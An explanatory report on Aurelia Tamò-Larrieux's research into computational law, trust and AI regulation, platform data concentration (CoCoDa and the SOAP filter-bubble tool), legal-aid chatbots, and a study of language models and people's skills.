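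Legitimacy and feasibility are connected. If a parliament uses the word "reasonable" in a statute, it usually leaves judges to decide what is reasonable, and they give their reasons in public. If an agency then automates the statute, a programmer may make that decision in code, where few citizens could find it. The authors therefore want non-specialists to understand more of both fields. They devote a chapter to education from primary school onwards, and they set exercises in which readers draw a legal decision tree and spot open-textured terms.

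Some governments want to deal with the problem while they are still drafting the law. According to the University of Lausanne page on her lab's projects, Switzerland, Denmark, Singapore and Canada are among the countries promoting "digital-ready" legislation, but nobody yet has a comprehensive and tested way to produce it. A related movement, Rules as Code, has no agreed definition, according to COHUBICOL's *Rules as Code*.

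Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher who led the European research project COHUBICOL, has an objection more fundamental than any of the 13 issues. In *The texture of text-driven normativity*, Hildebrandt describes modern law as norms that people express in natural language and set down in text. The meaning of such language is never completely fixed. In COHUBICOL's *Research Study on Text-Driven Law*, she argues that this makes law contestable, because people can challenge an interpretation that harms them. Suppose a benefit depends on the size of a "family" and an official leaves out a foster child. The parents can argue that the word covers the child, and a court may agree. If a program decides the claim instead, its answer is set before the parents apply, and it interprets and enforces the rule in a single step.

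On this view, open texture protects people, and a team that removes it to make a law computable also removes some of that protection. Hildebrandt warns that code can "freeze" the law in this way. Her project even asked whether the output of such systems should count as law, according to *Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law* on CORDIS, the EU's research portal. But the project also published vocabularies to help lawyers and developers understand each other, and called on them to work together to design legal protection into these systems.

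Tamò-Larrieux and her co-authors accept much of this. They cite Hildebrandt on freezing, and they acknowledge that lawmakers often choose vague words to cover situations they can't foresee. They propose keeping the code easy to change, showing competing interpretations and letting people challenge the result. That works fairly well for a tool that only informs people, since the foster parents can read its estimate and still make their case to an official.

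It works less well for a system that decides. A team can code three interpretations of "family", but someone may later come up with a fourth, as the pregnant driver in Texas did with "passengers". The authors' example of changing social norms raises a similar difficulty. In Switzerland, a law against unmarried couples living together remained formally valid well into the 1970s, although the authorities had stopped enforcing it. An automatic lock that followed the statute would have kept such couples out, and the authors concede that the system would have had to interpret morality to avoid this. A right of appeal helps only after the decision, and only those who have the time and knowledge to use it. The group has thus answered Hildebrandt more fully on how to build these systems carefully than on whether their decisions deserve the status of law.

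### Can regulation create trust in AI?

Many policymakers hope that the right rules will lead people to trust AI. The EU's AI Act grew partly out of an expert group's guidelines for "trustworthy AI", and a US executive order and the international Bletchley Declaration of 2023 used similar language. Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues, including Christoph Lutz, with whom she has also written about robots, examined this premise in *Regulating for trust* (2024). They took 16 factors from research on trust in automation, analysed how these affect one another, and assessed how far regulation could influence each.

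They found that law is more likely to affect trust when it regulates the types of task that AI may perform. If a legislature forbade software from setting prison sentences, for example, people would no longer have to wonder whether to trust it with that task. They found that law has less influence on habits of mind such as complacency, where people stop checking a system that usually works, and automation bias, where they favour its answer over other evidence. A rule can require a warning about these habits, but a clerk who has seen the software get 500 cases right may still approve the next one without reading it.

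This last example also shows why more trust isn't always better. People can trust a bad system because it is convenient, and they can stay suspicious of a system even when a law makes it more trustworthy by requiring testing and documentation. *Transparency you can trust* had already found mixed evidence that explanations raise trust. The 16-factor analysis rests on existing research, and the researchers did not measure whether any particular law had changed people's trust.

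### Distrust as a cause of regulation

The group then reversed the question and asked whether distrust leads politicians to regulate a technology in the first place. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024), in *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, divide the process into five phases. At first the state leaves a technology alone, then the public becomes aware of its effects, and then politicians take it up. Regulation follows, and finally a cooling-off phase in which authorities apply the rules. The researchers were most interested in the step from awareness to politics, and compared five cases:

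| Technology | Evidence of distrust | Political response |
|---|---|---|
| Early aviation | Accidents deterred passengers and investors | French law in 1924, US law in 1926 |
| Genetically modified organisms | Fear of unknown health effects, later hostility to American companies | EU directive in 1990, revised in 2001 |
| Disinformation | Fear for democracy after incidents from 2017 onwards | French law in 2018, then the EU's Digital Services Act |
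| Artificial intelligence | Worry about what might follow the 2016 breakthroughs, and official calls to "build trust" | AI Act proposed in 2021 |
| Self-checkouts in shops | No clear distrust found | No call for special EU rules found |

For AI, the researchers trace the change to 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go and Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for posting offensive messages. In October 2017 the European Council asked the Commission to act. The expert group's first report, in April 2019, used the word "trust" 145 times in 41 pages. The researchers infer that if officials say they must build trust, distrust is probably present. This inference is weak because officials may also talk about trust to encourage sales. In the same documents, officials repeatedly worry that Europe will fall behind the United States and China, which the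 researchers themselves treat as a second motive.

The researchers use self-checkouts to support a causal claim. Self-checkouts spread at about the same time as AI and also automate human work, yet the researchers found neither clear distrust nor a political campaign. One such case is weak evidence. AI has far more uses and can do far more damage, which might explain the difference without reference to distrust. The researchers infer that shoppers don't distrust the machines partly because more of them use them, but the use of AI has grown as well. In the case of genetically modified organisms, the hostility to American companies dates from the mid-1990s, so it can't have caused the 1990 directive.

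Guitton and colleagues say that distrust makes political action more likely but does not guarantee it, and that politicians may take up a technology for other reasons. They compare distrust to a short circuit, which starts a house fire only if something flammable is nearby, though other combinations of conditions can start one too. The paper is not quite consistent, since one of its tables lists distrust as a sufficient condition, while the text concludes that it needs other factors. The researchers do not establish what those factors are. Fear of job losses is common to the four regulated technologies, but self-checkouts also threaten cashiers' jobs.

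They advise governments to assess risks in depth before acting on distrust, which can draw attention away from a technology's benefits. They also call it misguided to focus on making a technology trustworthy, because so many connected factors shape trust that trying to influence any single one is "impossible". They cite *Regulating for trust* for this claim, but that paper is more optimistic and identifies rules likely to influence trust, such as limits on the tasks AI may perform.

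## What do her current projects do, and who pays for them?

Swiss and European public funders pay for Tamò-Larrieux's current research. Most of the projects began recently, and the findings published so far come from two of them, CoCoDa and a study of language models.

| Project | Funder | Subject | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoDa | SNSF | Control and data held by large online platforms | Early results published |
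| Bridging Justice (ARCL) | SNSF and Innosuisse | Legal AI for people with little access to lawyers | Began in August 2026 |
| DECODE | SNSF | Policies for data governance | Under way |
| REGULAIRE | European Union | How regulators learn | Recruiting doctoral candidates |
| Language models and skills | TA-SWISS | What AI does to people's abilities | Due to end in October 2026, early results published |

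### CoCoDa

CoCoDa stands for "Concentration of Control and Data". Its researchers regard filter bubbles, hateful content and privacy breaches as symptoms, and look for the cause in how much control and data a few dominant platforms hold. They want to measure this concentration and find ways to reduce it, with practical tests on social media and app stores.

University of St.Gallen's *SNSF and Palatin Foundation fund projects on artificial intelligence, child protection* (2025) lists the SNSF grant as CHF 1,118,716 over five years from June 2025. Maastricht University's *CoCoDa project receives funding from Swiss National Science Foundation* gives €1.2 million, which is about the same at 2025 exchange rates, but Maastricht and another partner, the Open Data Institute in London, both give the length as four years. Maastricht Law and Tech Lab's *Research* gives the start date as 2024 in one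 place and 2025 in another. June 2025 is the most specific date and probably marks the start of the funding.

Tamò-Larrieux and her doctoral candidate Alice Palmieri made up the Lausanne team. Simon Mayer and Luka Bekavac build software at St. Gallen, and Gijs van Dijck, Konrad Kollnig and Henry Tari are the participants from Maastricht. The Open Data Institute runs webinars and workshops to involve regulators and civil society.

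The team includes both lawyers and computer scientists because each discipline has only part of the solution. Computer scientists can collect platform data by scraping (copying it automatically from web pages or apps) or by asking users to donate their own records, but platforms obstruct some of these methods and the law gives them little support. Lawyers can invoke new rights of access in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), but these are of little use without knowing which data to request and how to analyse them. CoCoDa's "techno-legal" tools are meant to combine the two approaches.

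### What SOAP measures

The technical work is furthest along in SOAP, the System for Observing and Analyzing Posts. Bekavac developed it for a master's thesis, according to University of St.Gallen's *Trapped in the filter bubble* (2024), and Tamò-Larrieux co-authored the paper about it. Maastricht University counts SOAP among CoCoDa's early outputs, but the paper appeared in October 2024. If the grant began in June 2025, it can't have paid for SOAP's first version.

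*From Walls to Windows* (Bekavac, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) uses "filter bubble" to mean a fall over time in the diversity of what a platform recommends to a user. To create and measure one, a researcher gives SOAP a topic, such as aviation. The program logs in to Instagram and fetches the explore page, which contains 20 recommended posts. It saves each video or picture with its text, date, username and number of likes. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that can also process images and sound, then rates how well the post fits the topic. The program likes or comments on the posts that fit, pausing for one to three seconds between posts as a person might, and fetches the next page. In the tests, the researchers counted the result as a filter bubble when more than 75 per cent of posts were on the topic.

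Posts about aviation and kittens each dominated the feed within 150 posts, or about an hour of scrolling, and aviation reached 85 per cent. Posts about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict took up to 250 posts, or roughly two hours, to make up most of the recommendations. Bekavac also tested the 2024 US election and got a feed that was 85 per cent pro-Trump after an hour.

These percentages depend on the model's ratings, which Bekavac and colleagues checked against those of two human labellers on 95 posts per topic. The model's agreement with each person, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.72 and 0.77 for aviation and kittens. For the conflict it was only 0.42 and 0.50, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.74. The model gave very similar ratings when shown the same post five times, so its disagreement with people about the conflict is probably systematic rather than random.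 This disagreement also affects what Instagram recommends next, because the same ratings decide which posts the account likes.

The researchers acknowledge that their feeds are artificial. Few people like every aviation post they see and ignore everything else for an hour. SOAP shows that Instagram's recommender can produce a very narrow feed for such a user, but it can't show how many real users get one. The tool could be more useful for checking whether platforms follow specific rules, such as the EU ban on showing personalised advertising to minors. Automatic labelling also spares researchers from watching large numbers of violent posts.

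The legality of scraping is unclear. Copying posts may infringe copyright or the platform's rights in its database, and researchers must themselves comply with data protection law. SOAP's developers therefore limited it to public posts, which reduces the privacy problem but doesn't settle whether the copying infringes copyright.

### The legal route to platform data

Only the platform has data on what all its real users see, and Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers request it. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises platforms, with a research question, a work plan and the systemic risk they want to study. If the coordinator approves them, the request goes to the platform, which can grant it or propose changes. For example, a team could use SOAP to find that a feed quickly narrows to extreme dieting, then use Article 40 to request figures on how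 many teenagers receive such a feed.

*The Great Data Standoff* (2025) calls the procedure complex and notes that every application has to concern a systemic risk, a term the DSA describes very broadly and doesn't clearly define. The dieting team might therefore have to argue about whether its subject qualifies before it sees any data. The right also covers only research on risks in the EU, so it wouldn't help with a study of risks in Switzerland alone. Switzerland published a preliminary draft of its own law on communication platforms and search engines in October 2025.

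CoCoDa's lawyers have worked on the missing definition of systemic risk. In *Systemic risks of dominant online platforms*, Palmieri, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux (2026) reviewed earlier literature and case law and grouped the findings by the structure of systemic risks, their sources and their impact on society. They also built a framework for deciding when a risk is serious enough to count as systemic. An applicant can use the framework to justify a request, but it doesn't bind the coordinator or the platform.

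### What platforms disclose about themselves

Platforms also have to publish transparency reports on their own conduct. Researchers in Lausanne and Maastricht quantitatively analyzed a large collection of these reports to examine how well the reporting duties address the risks of concentrated control and data. Maastricht University announced that the analysis was done but gave no results.

CoCoDa's researchers used AI to turn their initial findings into a playlist of six songs. One of them, "The Word That Isn't There", is about platforms that play down risks in official reports or obscure them through their choice of words. This is the nearest thing to a stated finding, but the University of St.Gallen describes the song in a single sentence, without figures or a method, so it is weak evidence by itself.

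Outside evidence supports this. ECNL (2026), a European civil society organisation, examined three years of the risk assessments that the DSA requires, which are separate from the transparency reports. Each was over 100 pages long but too unspecific to answer some central questions about harm to fundamental rights. The assessments from the second and third years were better structured and easier to read, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content.

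### Bridging Justice

Tamò-Larrieux's other large project, Bridging Justice, began in August 2026. Also known as ARCL (Accessible, Reliable, and Collaborative AI for Law), it aims to build AI tools for Swiss law that help migrants and people on low incomes, who may be unable to pay a lawyer or understand legal language.

The money comes from BRIDGE Discovery, a joint programme of the SNSF and the Swiss innovation agency Innosuisse for research with a practical use. In the 2025 call, the funders chose 15 of 108 proposals and awarded CHF 22 million in total, an average of just under CHF 1.5 million each, according to SNSF's *BRIDGE Discovery projects focus on digital technology*. The SNSF did not break the total down by project. For the 2026 call, University of Basel's *BRIDGE Discovery 2025* lists a maximum of CHF 850,000 per applicant over four years and CHF 2.5 million per project.

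Tamò-Larrieux obtained the grant with Mayer and Yash Raj Shrestha of Lausanne. Their practical partner is Caritas Switzerland, a charity that supports refugees and people in poverty. The Swiss Refugee Council and the Future Society Hub also work with them.

ARCL's *Bridging Justice* describes two tools, one for legal professionals who work in legal aid with few resources and one for laypeople. An adviser might use the first to find the rules on a client's residence permit, then check the answer against the statute before passing it on. A migrant who asks the second tool the same question may have no way to check the answer, so an error is more dangerous and the tool needs stricter testing.

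The researchers plan to study what keeps people from using the law, then develop and validate the tools with Caritas. Next they will observe how both groups use them and measure the impact before releasing the tools to the public. ARCL's researchers have not specified which outcomes they will measure. A chatbot can answer most test questions correctly and still do little for users who don't trust the answer, or who understand it but miss the deadline for an appeal. Comparing what happens to people with and without the tool would be harder than counting correct answers, but it would better show whether access to justice had improved.

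The team has no results yet, but it has held a kick-off meeting and called for contributions to a workshop on how to build legal AI that represents everyday legal problems. The workshop is on 8 December 2026 at JURIX, an annual conference on computing and law.

### OpenJustice and the errors of legal chatbots

Bridging Justice builds on earlier work, including OpenJustice for Switzerland. Tamò-Larrieux's Lausanne lab worked on that project with the Conflict Analytics Lab at Queen's University in Canada, which runs the OpenJustice platform. According to the University of Lausanne, the aim was to use Swiss legal data to create a small language model for legal questions, then test whether it improved people's access to justice.

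A prototype dealt with a more immediate difficulty, which *OpenJustice* (Merane, David and colleagues) calls "the prompting problem". In the paper's example, a user asks what happens under Swiss law to someone who smokes cannabis and has nine grams of it, and whether the police can seize it. Swiss law exempts possession of up to ten grams from punishment if it is for personal use, so a lawyer would first ask whether the person intended to sell any. Someone without legal training may not know that this matters, and a chatbot that answers immediately has to guess the person's intent.

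In the prototype, legal experts write a dialogue flow, a visible sequence of questions and answers for one type of problem. Developers add relevant documents, and the chatbot retrieves passages from them to support its replies. The flow makes the chatbot more likely to ask for the decisive fact, and the documents give it a more reliable source than its training data. The chatbot can still make errors, such as misreading the right passage, and experts have to write and update a flow for each subject. Swiss cantons also have their own laws, so an answer that is correct in Zurich may be wrong in Geneva. Merane and colleagues listed cantonal variations, more dialogue flows and further bug-fixing as next steps, but published no error rate.

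Measuring such errors was a main subject of the expert workshop that Tamò-Larrieux's lab held in June 2025, which a Caritas representative attended. According to the programme in the University of Lausanne's *Access to Justice* (2025), the second day was about benchmarking, which means testing systems on a common set of tasks. One talk was about how to evaluate reliability when there is no agreed correct answer. This is a serious obstacle for legal AI because a benchmark that accepts only one reading of a word open to interpretation would mark other defensible readings as errors.

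### DECODE and REGULAIRE

DECODE returns to the subject of Tamò-Larrieux's doctorate. The University of St.Gallen says the project aims for evidence-based, people-focused data governance policies that use "privacy-enhancing design and code". The neighbourhood totals from smart meters are one example. The announcement names the SNSF as the funder but gives no sum, dates or findings. A separate, earlier EU project also called DECODE set out to build and test a decentralised system through which people could manage their online identity and decide who may use their data, according to CORDIS.

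Tamò-Larrieux's St. Gallen chair has joined REGULAIRE ("Regulatory Learning for the Governance of Transformative Technologies"), a doctoral network. The EU pays for it through the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, its programme for training researchers. Technical University Munich leads the network, which will train 15 doctoral candidates (Lönnqvist, 2026, *MSCA Doctoral Network on Knowledge and Practices for AI Governance Awarded*). The EU approved 141 of 1,616 applications in the same funding call.

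The network's researchers will study how lawmakers and authorities adapt when a technology changes faster than their usual procedures. At Lund University, one of the partners, possible topics include how to regulate fast-changing technologies such as AI and how public authorities coordinate their work. Candidates will spend part of their training with other partners, which include business schools and public bodies. Lund planned to recruit its candidate in autumn 2026.

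### Language models and people's skills

TA-SWISS, the Swiss foundation for technology assessment, commissioned a study of how large language models affect people's abilities, and of which abilities will matter most and how to preserve them. The study runs from October 2024 to October 2026, according to EPTA's *Large language models*. Manuela Paolini e Silva, one of Tamò-Larrieux's doctoral candidates, studied the effects on education and the workforce.

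One part of the study, *Which Skills Debate Reaches the Public* (Reveilhac, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), compares 246 English-language research reviews on the subject with 4,610 passages from Swiss news articles in German and French, all from 2022 to 2025. Tamò-Larrieux is the sixth of its nine authors. The researchers used software to group the texts into themes by similarity of meaning. A theme about students, learning and education accounted for 51 per cent of the reviews on work and most of those on education, but only 1.5 per cent of the news passages (about 70).

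The search terms explain part of this gap. A review counted as being about education only if it mentioned students or pupils, whereas a news article only had to mention AI and skills. The reviews on work are a fairer comparison, because that search required no word about schooling. In their abstract, Reveilhac and colleagues describe the largest group of news passages, 53 per cent, as a broad discussion of AI and skills, but under their method this group is the leftover category for passages that fit no clear theme.

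A separate map of the words in the news articles suggests that coverage moved from the novelty of ChatGPT to its uses, and by 2025 to jobs and whether AI will replace people. The articles rarely discussed reflective use of AI or knowledge of how to work with it well, both prominent in the research. Reveilhac and colleagues conclude that public debate may become merely reactive if it centres on job losses, and want science communicators to explain how people can develop and protect their skills. They did not survey readers, so the effect of this coverage on public opinion is still untested.
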